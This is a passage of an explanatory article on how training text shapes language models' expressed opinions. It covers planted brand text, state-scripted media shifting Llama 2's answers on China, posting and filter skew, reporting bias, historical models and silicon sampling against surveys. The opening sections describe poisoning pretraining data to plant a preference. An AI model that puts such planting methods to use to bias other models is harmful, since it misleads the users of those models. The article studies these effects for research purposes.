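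The preference wasn't proportional to the amount of planted text. In the larger model, increasing the planted text tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, made almost no difference. Even the smaller amount may have dominated the text comparing the two brands, because the subject is so narrow. But a model that matched such text would favour the planted brand nearly every time, and these models did so in less than three-quarters of cases. The score records only which brand a model preferred, not how strongly.

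Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues turned the models into assistants by training them on ordinary example conversations. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest. Stereotypes and political leanings survived the post-training of OLMo models much better, perhaps because they came from patterns throughout the corpus. The testing method may also explain part of the drop, because the researchers tested the base models in the same format as the planted passages but the assistants in a chat format, which might not bring out the preference as well.

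### State media

Governments already plant opinions on a large scale. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues further trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, or on random Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same kind of English-language post-training.

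The researchers asked each model 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 given instruction tuning but no extra Chinese text. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page accompanying the study, describes this baseline. If the extra text had no effect, each model would give the more favourable of the two answers half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

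All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After each model had trained on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on random web pages said yes, as did the baseline. The one trained on unscripted news said no and described China's political system as a hybrid. The one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

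The comparison with matched news holds the subject fixed, so the difference comes from how the articles treat it. As with the brands, the experiment establishes the direction of the change but doesn't measure its size. The 80% isn't the share of favourable answers. A model that became very slightly more favourable on every question would score 100%, while one that became strongly favourable on half the questions and didn't change on the rest might score about 75%.

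Commercial models show the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about Chinese politics asked in Chinese and in English, after the answers were translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. Waight and colleagues got similar results with newer models. This comparison can't isolate the effect of state media as the experiment with Llama does, because the models' training text is private and ordinary Chinese writers may also write more favourably about the Chinese government than English-language writers do.

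The researchers also searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for passages that overlapped with scripted articles or with articles from a government-backed news app. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other websites. Next-token training does not distinguish copies of one source from independently written pages, so a single government script can influence a model as much as thousands of independent writers.

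## Where the written record differs from the people

Models learn from text, and the amount of text on each side of a question can differ greatly from the number of people on each side. This problem is common, and a government script copied onto thousands of websites is an extreme case of it.

### A few people write most of the posts

Suppose a website has two groups of users, one of which posts far more than the other.

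| | Share of users | Share of posts | Back a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent posters | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 20% | 40% |

Support for the policy is 43% when counted by user (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40) and 64% when counted by post (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40). A model that reproduced the posts perfectly would therefore show a clear majority for a policy that most users don't support.

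The error is the product of two differences. Frequent posters' share of the text is 70 percentage points higher than their share of the users, and their support for the policy is 30 points higher than everyone else's, so the error is 0.7 × 30 = 21 points. If frequent posters had the same views as everyone else, there would be no error, no matter how much more they posted.

A small share of users produces most of the posts on Twitter and TikTok. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in the Pew report *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. These users were also more likely to be women and to tweet about politics. A later Pew report, *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (2024), found that the most active quarter of adult users posted 98% of the public videos from adult users, and that about half of adult users had never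 posted any.

Keeping one post per user would bring the figure in the example back to 43%. Palakodety and colleagues could do this with their Indian comments because they knew which account had written each one. Developers who collect text from all over the web seldom know who wrote a page. They can delete exact copies, but that doesn't help when one person has written a thousand different posts.

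### Filters choose among the writers

Developers then discard most of the web text they collect, and their filters keep some writers' text more often than others'. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, applied a filter like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school in a wealthier, more educated and more urban area. The ratings didn't match other measures of quality, such as factual reliability or literary prizes.

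Filtering pages with a simple word list can have a larger effect. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimates that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in white-aligned English. At those rates, if a collection were 10% African American English and 90% white-aligned English, the filter would cut the share of African American English to 6.4%.

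In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied ten filters using 10.3 million web pages where site owners described themselves. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and some language detectors missed English pages from particular parts of the world. None of these studies measured opinions. A filter changes the balance of opinion only if the writers it removes disagree with those it keeps, as in the posting example.

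### What people leave out

The written record would be skewed even if everyone wrote the same amount, because people write about what is notable and leave out what is obvious. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In a large collection of web text, they found "murdered" about seven times as often as "blinked", and "was late" about 73 times as often as "was punctual".

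Suppose 90% of buses arrive on time, and passengers post about one in 1,000 punctual journeys and one in 20 late ones. Then 100,000 journeys would produce 90 posts about punctual buses and 500 about late ones. If a model reproduced these posts perfectly, about 85% of the posts sampled from it would describe a late bus, although only 10% of buses are late.

Language models can partly correct for reporting bias, because they generalise from related text instead of just counting phrases. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that models gave better estimates than raw counts for common things that people rarely mention. But the models overestimated very rare events, which exaggerated a bias already present in their training text.

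Colours make a convenient test because researchers can ask people what colour things are. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours mentioned in text and with the probabilities in language models. The models' colours correlated more strongly with the text than with people's judgments, as one would expect if the models had learned the text's proportions rather than the world's. Models that had also trained on images did better.

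*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material, size and which things appear together, for more than 5,000 subjects. Training on images again helped but didn't remove the bias, and larger models were no better than small ones. All these models are old and small by current standards. A current assistant can easily answer that bananas are usually yellow, but the mix of banana colors in its stories may still not match reality.

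Opinions are probably subject to reporting bias too, so a view that nearly everyone holds can produce less text than the complaints of a few people. Hardly anyone writes that they approve of street lighting, but someone whose street has just lost its lights may write about it at length.

### Jobs and labour statistics

Employment is one of the few subjects with official figures for the whole population. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, compared these figures with GPT-2's output. They gave the model openings such as "The woman works as a", varying gender along with characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, and collected 396,000 completions.

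GPT-2 gave women a narrower and more stereotypical range of jobs than men, but for most occupations its split between men and women was similar to the one in US labour statistics. Where the two differed, the model tended to be closer to an equal split. This is some of the best evidence that a model's proportions can resemble a population's, although its training text came from web pages rather than a census. Reporting bias may even have made the proportions more similar, if writers are more likely to mention a person's gender when it is unusual for the job.

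Later studies of assistants found a worse match. In *Gender Bias and Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four assistants ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. The assistants were three to six times as likely to choose the job that fitted the stereotype for the pronoun's gender. Their choices were closer to people's beliefs about who does which job than to official statistics, and more extreme than either. The form of the question may explain some of this, because a model that always picks the more probable of two answers will give an answer with a 70% probability 100% of the time.

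In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write stories about people in various occupations instead of giving them forced choices. The models overrepresented women, which the researchers attribute to post-training. But the share of women still varied between occupations in a way that matched human stereotypes more closely than labour data. Post-training seems to have raised the overall share of women without removing the associations between gender and particular jobs.

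### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on old writing provide a natural experiment, because they are trained in much the same way as modern models but on text by different writers. In a 2024 opinion article in *PNAS*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues proposed using such models to study the psychology of people who lived in the past. They hoped the models would capture the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the old texts, so that the answers of simulated individuals could "reflect the psychology of past societies" (quoted in Popular Science, *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*).

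In the Scientific American interview *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum said that current models resemble people in Western, English-speaking countries more than people elsewhere, presumably because those countries supply most of the text. He reasoned that a model trained on a different corpus should therefore capture a different culture.

Several research groups have since built historical models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with a later cutoff, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small Polish models.

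| Model | Parameters | Period of the text | Tokens of text | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 54 billion | Books from Harvard's library (97.7%) |
| talkie | 13 billion | Up to 1930 | 260 billion | Books, newspapers, journals, patents, court cases |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47 to 349 million | 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion | Scanned Polish periodicals and books |

These models do express old opinions. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), talkie and GPT-5.5 completed sentences about 12 moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. The two models took opposite sides on ten. The researchers picked some of the questions from those where public attitudes had changed most, so the models would probably agree more often on other subjects.

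The Polish models reproduce the antisemitism of their period. When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia" in period spelling, the 107-million-parameter model wrote a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic study and invented contradictory population figures. Because the prompt named the topic, these outputs show only that the models learned the association. They don't measure how often the prejudice appears without prompting.

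Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 prompts from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of the continuations (320) mentioned one. He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 3% to 24%. Five modern language models scored a similar set of continuations, but they disagreed too much to settle the matter, as the highest rate was 6.3 times the lowest. Kocur also didn't count prejudiced passages in the corpus, so nobody knows whether the model's output is more or less prejudiced than the text it was trained on.

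Spelling let Kocur compare proportions directly. Polish writers of the period spelled words like "commission" in two ways, *komisya* and the newer *komisja*. The newer form made up 33% of cases in text held out of training and 27% in the largest model's output. The difference is well within the margins of error, which are wide, at about 16 percentage points either way. When Kocur put four passages in the older spelling before the prompt, the newer form fell to 3%. The model had learned roughly how common each spelling was and that a writer who uses one tends to keep using it.

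### Which people the archives preserve

Far fewer people could publish in the nineteenth century than can post online now, and only some of what they published survives. Almost all of TypewriterLM's text comes from the collections of one university library. About four-fifths of the Polish text comes from one digitising institution, and the corpus lacks the Polish National Library's newspapers, which Kocur could not download when he built it.

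This skew appears in talkie's answers to repeated questions. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking 70 copies of the model about their profession, age and home. The speakers in the answers were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and tended to have the professions of well-off, literate people, such as physician and journalist. A real sample of English speakers at any time before 1931 would be about half female and include far more labourers and servants.

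Talkie's answers also reflect different periods. Breen asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860, seventy years before its cutoff. In one answer, the president was James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, and in another it was Herbert Hoover, who took office in 1929. A poll of talkie without a date in the prompt therefore mixes several generations in unknown proportions.

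Varnum acknowledges in the Scientific American interview that surviving texts overrepresent educated elites. To correct for this, he suggests weighting a model's answers using what psychologists know about social class today, and comparing the results with other historical evidence. The weighting would work only if class affected people's attitudes then as it does now, and whether it did is one of the things historical models were supposed to help discover. Weighting also can't recover views that nobody wrote down.

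Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who helped build the Ranke-4B family of historical models, are more hopeful in *History LLMs* that such models will extend measurements of attitudes to periods before surveys existed. They also report an objection from another researcher, Ahmad, that which archives survive, what people choose to digitise and which languages dominate all shape what these models learn.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) goes further, arguing that historical language models represent the surviving archive, not past minds or populations. It distinguishes claims about texts, public discourse and populations, each needing more evidence than the last. The Polish models can support a claim that newspapers printed antisemitic columns. It would take more evidence to show that this was a normal way to discuss Galicia, and still more to establish what share of Poles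 agreed.

### Knowledge from after the cutoff

If later text gets into the training corpus, a historical model may pick up later opinions. Talkie has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues filtered its training text for anachronisms, but documents can have the wrong date or contain a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue.

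Luo and colleagues tested for such leaks by asking models about historical events. One assistant version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated 6.2% of 576 events from before its cutoff and 0.1% of 1,168 later ones. The low second figure is only limited evidence against leaks, because a model that recalls so few events from its own period would also fail to recall most of any later events that had leaked into its training text. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked facts.

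Even a small amount of leaked text could affect a model. Kocur estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of his corpus dates from after 1918. Graf and colleagues changed a model's preference between two brands with less planted text than that. However, all of their planted text was about those two brands, while leaked text is likely to cover many subjects.

Post-training adds further modern influence. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books. They then trained it to produce answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of online lists.

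Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by limiting each training answer to words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, and a modern model helped choose which answers to keep. Even old books can shift a model at this stage. Breen attributes talkie's Victorian manner in conversation to books such as an 1859 etiquette guide, and thinks the base model fits the 1920s much better.

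### The Chronologic benchmark

Prompting a modern model to imitate the past avoids the need to train a historical one, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that giving it examples of old prose did not produce convincing period style. Fine-tuning produced text that passed an automated judge but did not convince human readers.

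*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for both kinds of model, with 866 questions whose answers come almost entirely from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. The researchers avoided famous authors, whose work modern models might have memorised, and looked for underrepresented ones, including women, a formerly enslaved man and writers published in Bombay and Tokyo.

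Each question comes with a description of its source. One is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and its source is a 1922 history by an Indian nationalist. The real answer credits Indians themselves, while one of the wrong answers, from an 1882 British colonial report, credits Macaulay. A model therefore has to match the writer's point of view as well as the period.

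The researchers scored the models in two ways. For models with public weights, they compared the average probability per token of the real answer with that of three to seven wrong answers, some factually false and others anachronistic in style. The table shows how often the real answer had the highest probability. The third row shows results for a model with talkie's design and training budget but trained on modern web pages.

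| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, post-trained | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

The comparison between talkie and its twin is good evidence that training on old text makes a model's probabilities more like those of past writers, but the scores are still low. Each question has one real answer and three to seven wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% to 25% of the time, and talkie's 24.9% on writing questions may be little better than chance. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model's probabilities are yet good enough to support research on how language varied with social context.

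In the second method, the models wrote their own answers, and Claude models compared these with the real and wrong answers. For writing questions, the researchers set the scale so that a real answer from the period scores 90 on average.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
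| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The large modern models score much higher than talkie on writing questions. A check with human readers suggests that each 10-point gap in score adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. By that measure, readers would prefer GPT-5.6 to talkie about 69% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the requested date to within about four years on average, while talkie's prose was about 13 years too modern.

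The models use the description of the source. GPT-5.4's score on writing questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the descriptions were wrong. But modern models exaggerate how the past differed from the present, for example by making female characters too pious or filling nineteenth-century dialogue with "thee" and "thou". A poll of such characters would probably overstate how pious Victorian women were.

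The score for written answers measures only whether a model can produce a plausible answer, so a model that gave the same one every time could still score highly, even if the writers of the period had been evenly divided. Comparing probabilities comes closer to testing proportions, but it tests whether a real passage gets a higher probability than a few wrong ones, not what share of writers held each view. The benchmark also relies on published writing, which the researchers recognise mostly reflects elite experience.

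### Almost no polls to check against

People may treat a historical model's output as evidence of past public opinion even when nobody has checked it. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 121 people talked to the historical model talkie and tried to predict its moral judgments. They rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good on a seven-point scale, and their average rating fell from 5.49 before the task to 4.66 afterwards. Among 119 people who did the same with GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

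Talkie can't be compared with a Gallup poll from 1930 because the Gallup polls began only in 1935. Yakura and colleagues instead used the oldest Gallup results they could find on eight of their questions, dating from 1936 to 1969. Talkie's most common answer matched the majority of respondents on five of the eight. Tossing a coin for each question would do at least that well 36% of the time, so this is no evidence that talkie reflects public opinion. The researchers present the comparison as a check on the model's voice, not as a test against the opinion of its own time.

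The three disagreements are equally hard to interpret. Opinion may have changed between 1930 and the poll, published writers may have disagreed with the public, or the model may have misrepresented the writers. The early polls were also flawed, because pollsters chose respondents by quota instead of at random and interviewed too few women, Black people and southerners (Berinsky, 2006, *American Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*).

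Models with slightly later cutoffs would allow a better test. The Ranke-4B family includes cutoffs as late as 1946, so researchers could remove the gap in time by comparing its later models with a decade of polls from the same years as their most recent text. Counting the opinions in the training text as well would help separate the models' errors from differences between writers and the public.

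## Comparing model answers with opinion surveys

The text used to train historical models predates almost all polling, but researchers can compare modern models with thousands of surveys. Such a comparison tests every step between the public and the coded answer at once, so a disagreement between a model and a survey doesn't show which step failed. Researchers can still use the comparison to test whether the model could replace the survey. To do that, the model has to match the survey's overall percentages, its answers have to vary as much as people's do, and each simulated person's answers have to go together the way a real person's do.

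### How silicon sampling works

In a typical recent study, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), Lam, Voo and Ma used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 people in Singapore who took part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals.

The researchers turned each real respondent into a short description based on 14 facts, such as age, religion, ethnicity, job and parents' education. They wrote a prompt that gave the setting (a researcher's visit in 2020) and the description, and told the model to answer as that person. The survey questions followed, with numbered options. The model replied with an option number for each question, at temperature 1. The researchers repeated this 30 times per respondent, producing 60,360 simulated respondents, and compared their answers with the real respondents' answers.

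The descriptions come from a representative sample, as in Argyle and colleagues' method, so errors in the totals usually come from the model's answers for particular kinds of people.

Most researchers ask the model one or a few questions at a time and start a new session each time. Lam and colleagues found this approach in 66 of 75 preprints, while 17 put the whole questionnaire in a single prompt (eight did both). New sessions stop earlier questions from influencing later answers, but they also leave the description of the simulated person as the only link between that person's answers. Lam and colleagues tried both approaches. Separate sessions cost about $600 and single prompts about $300, far less than sending interviewers to 2,000 homes.

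### The first comparisons

Argyle and colleagues, who introduced the method, gave GPT-3 descriptions of respondents to the American National Election Studies and recorded the probability it assigned to each one voting Republican. The table compares the average probability with the respondents' own reports of how they voted.

| Election | GPT-3 | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
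| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

The errors are 1.3, 4.5 and 6.0 percentage points, which is impressively small for a model not trained for the task. But the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, which are strong predictors of a vote. The model also got the trend wrong. Between 2016 and 2020, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points in the survey but rose by 4 points in GPT-3's answers.

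Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine models on a much wider range of subjects, using OpinionQA, their collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. In the main test, they gave the model no description of a person and compared its probabilities for each answer option's letter with the American public's answers.

Many of the questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". If everyone chooses the first, a model that always chooses the second is less wrong than one that always chooses the last, but the total variation distance is 1 for both. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale each share has to move. They converted it to a score from 0 to 1:

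alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (number of options − 1)

Each of 60 demographic groups gave answers closer to the overall public's than any of the models did. On most topics, the models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change.

OpenAI's models gave answers further from the public's after training on human feedback. The newest model tested, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option. It gave Joe Biden, then president, an approval rating of over 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups.

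Telling the models which group to represent, in a test with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, improved most of them only modestly. They still represented some groups better than others. These results favor the models, because they count only the best of three prompt styles for each question.

### Random answers and the order of options

A model can get a high alignment score without having learned any opinions. Suppose the public splits 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% across four ordered options. A model that chooses uniformly at random scores 0.87, while one that always gives the public's most common answer scores 0.77. The base models in OpinionQA scored between about 0.77 and 0.82 against groups of different political ideologies, and the highest scores came from ada, one of the smallest models.

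In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave dozens of models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The models favoured options in particular positions or with particular labels, such as "A". When the researchers randomised the order of the options to cancel this out, the models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, regardless of model size. The groups the models seemed to represent best were simply those whose own answers were spread most evenly.

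This could explain why the base models in OpinionQA seemed closest to moderates and people on low incomes. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the order of the options, but a model that answers nearly at random would also pass that check. But random answering can't explain the tuned model's 99% approval of Biden, so the evidence of collapse in that model is stronger than the evidence about whom the base models represent.

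The order of facts in a person's description can also affect a model's answers. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the same 200 people 100 times, with the facts in a random order each time. Support for one position on abortion was 21% in the lowest run and 41% in the highest, but the standard deviation across runs was about 2 points on a typical question. Some of that variation may be due to sampling chance rather than the order.

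### Percentages in newer studies

Shor and colleagues' main test covers 30 policy questions that more than 17,000 Americans answered in 2021, and about 30 models, from ones small enough for a laptop to commercial models such as Grok 4.1 Fast. For each policy, they compared the share of simulated respondents in favour with the share of real ones. The median error ranged from 6.5 percentage points for the two best models, one of which was Grok 4.1 Fast, to 23 for the worst. Grok 4.1 Fast was still 38 points off on one policy, and every model was off by more than 25 points on at least one.

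The overall figures also hide larger errors within groups. The table shows GPT-3.5's average error across the 30 policies.

| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 10.3 points |
| Democrats | 17.6 points |
| Independents | 16.7 points |
| Republicans | 29.5 points |
| Black Republicans | 26.9 points |

The average error across the three party groups, weighted by group size, is about 21 points, twice the error for all respondents combined. The combined error is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model can make Democrats too favourable to a policy and Republicans too hostile, and still get the total about right. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party when choosing answers and much less on a person's other characteristics, which would exaggerate the differences between parties in this way.

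They also conclude that models do much worse on rare groups, such as Black Republicans. The table doesn't support this for GPT-3.5, whose error for Black Republicans is slightly smaller than its error for Republicans in general. Party seems to matter more than the rarity of the group.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report a similar pattern with a different cause. Their simulated sample was off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model's answers for every group were too close to an even split, which made the parties too similar instead of too different. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result.

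In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) sorted Americans into 20 small groups by ideology, race and gender, and had GPT-4o-mini answer 84 policy questions 20 times as a member of each group. The average simulated answer was off by about a quarter of the response scale, or roughly 25 percentage points on a yes/no question.

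In many cases all 20 answers were identical, which accounts for much of the error. Asking the model to estimate the percentages directly gave more accurate results.

Gong and colleagues also tried to predict how large the role-playing error would be from the question and the group. Their predictions were less accurate than assuming the average error every time. Someone using the method on a new question would therefore have little idea which results to trust.

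### Recalling published polls

Models may sometimes match a poll because their training text included its results. A model trained on text reporting that 60% of Americans support a policy could reproduce the figure without having learned anything from what ordinary people write. Many of these studies can't rule this out. For example, GPT-4o-mini's training text runs to October 2023, and Gong and colleagues used a survey published in March 2023. They think the training text is unlikely to have included results for their 20 groups, but they can't rule it out.

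The 2020 election partly answers the objection that GPT-3 could have learned election results from its training text, which ended in 2019. Argyle and colleagues found that the model's 2020 estimate was still within 6 points, though this was its largest error of the three elections.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares five polls taken between July and October with answers that nine model configurations gave almost daily during the 2024 election campaign. The prompt asked each model to predict, without playing a voter, what percentage of voters would have a favourable opinion of a candidate.

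Every model overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted over 80%. For Donald Trump the errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Parikh and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on a decade of coverage of Trump but much less of Harris as a presidential candidate. The errors fit the idea that accuracy depends on training on text about similar polls, but they also fit other explanations, including a bias towards Democrats. Web search didn't consistently improve the predictions.

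The comparison with polls is also imperfect because the models predicted the answers of people who would vote in November, while three of the five polls covered all adults and the other two covered only registered or likely voters. This difference is too small to explain a prediction of 80%, but it could explain errors of a few points. Parikh and colleagues also had to exclude models that refused to give a figure, which might have been more cautious than the rest.

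New questions make a fairer test because the model has no published results to recall. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to Americans and had a model answer as the same people. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* gives the results for three of the questions. The first was how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market.

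| Answer | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 20% | 0% |
| Somewhat important | 43% | 100% |
| Neither | 23% | 0% |
| Somewhat unimportant | 10% | 0% |
| Very unimportant | 5% | 0% |

The model gave the most common survey answer for every simulated respondent. The total variation distance between the simulated and survey answers is about 0.57, so about 57% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the survey distribution.

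The distances on the other two questions are about 0.5. One asked how often it had been easy to get healthcare in the past six months. No simulated respondent chose "always", which was the most common real answer at 43%. The model had learned that richer people get healthcare more easily, but it greatly exaggerated the difference. Among simulated people, 96% of those with incomes above $150,000 answered "usually", and none of those with incomes below $50,000 did. The real shares were 34% and 33%, while "always" rose from 40% in the poorest group to 50% in the richest. The model also exaggerated the effect of education. Among simulated people, 67% of those with at least a four-year degree answered "usually", compared with 17% of those with no more than a high school education. The real shares were 38% and 31%.

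The third question asked how often people unplug from all digital devices, and the model reversed the difference between the parties. In its output, 7% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans answered "rarely", while the real shares were 31% and 24%.

These questions are new, but they also cover different subjects. Party barely predicts how often someone turns off their phone, so a model that relies on party would do badly even if recall played no part. New questions on familiar political subjects would separate the two explanations better. *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, an earlier Verasight report by Morris, found average errors of 4 to 23 points depending on the model, and larger errors on questions that went beyond the models' training data.

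*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies that were unpublished when the model was trained. This is good evidence that models can predict which messages change people's answers, but it doesn't show that their percentages are accurate. An experiment measures the difference between two versions of a survey, so a model that is 10 points too high on both can still get the effect right.

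### How much the answers vary

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate political and social groups from 0 to 100 as if it were answering the American National Election Studies. The average ratings were close to the survey's, but the simulated ratings varied less, and the links between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed from those in the survey. The same prompt also gave different results three months later.

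Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, also found too little variation in the models' answers. The direction of the error changed from topic to topic, with no consistent lean towards one social group, so an analyst couldn't correct the answers by adjusting for a constant liberal bias.

The Singapore study tested whether a much newer model has the same problem. The table shows some of Lam and colleagues' results for separate sessions, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). SD is the standard deviation.

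| Subject | Real average | Simulated average | Real SD | Simulated SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Suicide | 2.42 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.42 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4's answers varied less than people's on all 27 questions. On average, the standard deviation of its answers was 24% of that of people's answers. On eight questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. No simulated person rated benefits fraud as even slightly justifiable, while real people's average rating was 2.51.

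The averages were better, typically off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but collapse affects them too. When most people choose 1 and a minority choose something higher, a model that always answers 1 matches the most common answer but underestimates the average. The errors in the table also fit Boelaert and colleagues' finding, since the simulated Singaporeans were too tolerant of divorce and too strict about suicide.

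A model can lose most of the variation even if it knows each group's average exactly. The variance of a population's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Suppose half of a population is under 40 and averages 6 on a ten-point question, the other half averages 4, and the standard deviation within each half is 2.8. The variance is 1 between the groups and 7.84 within them, so the overall standard deviation is about 3. A model that always answers 6 for people under 40 and 4 for everyone else gets both group averages right, but the standard deviation of its answers is only 1. People within a demographic group usually differ from each other much more than the group averages do, so a model like this loses most of the variation.

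Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, argue that other prediction methods share this problem. Any method that makes a best guess for each person will drift towards common answers. They predicted the answers of Taiwanese voters with three language models and with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. The random forest kept 72% of the real standard deviation on average, compared with 67%, 84% and 85% for the language models.

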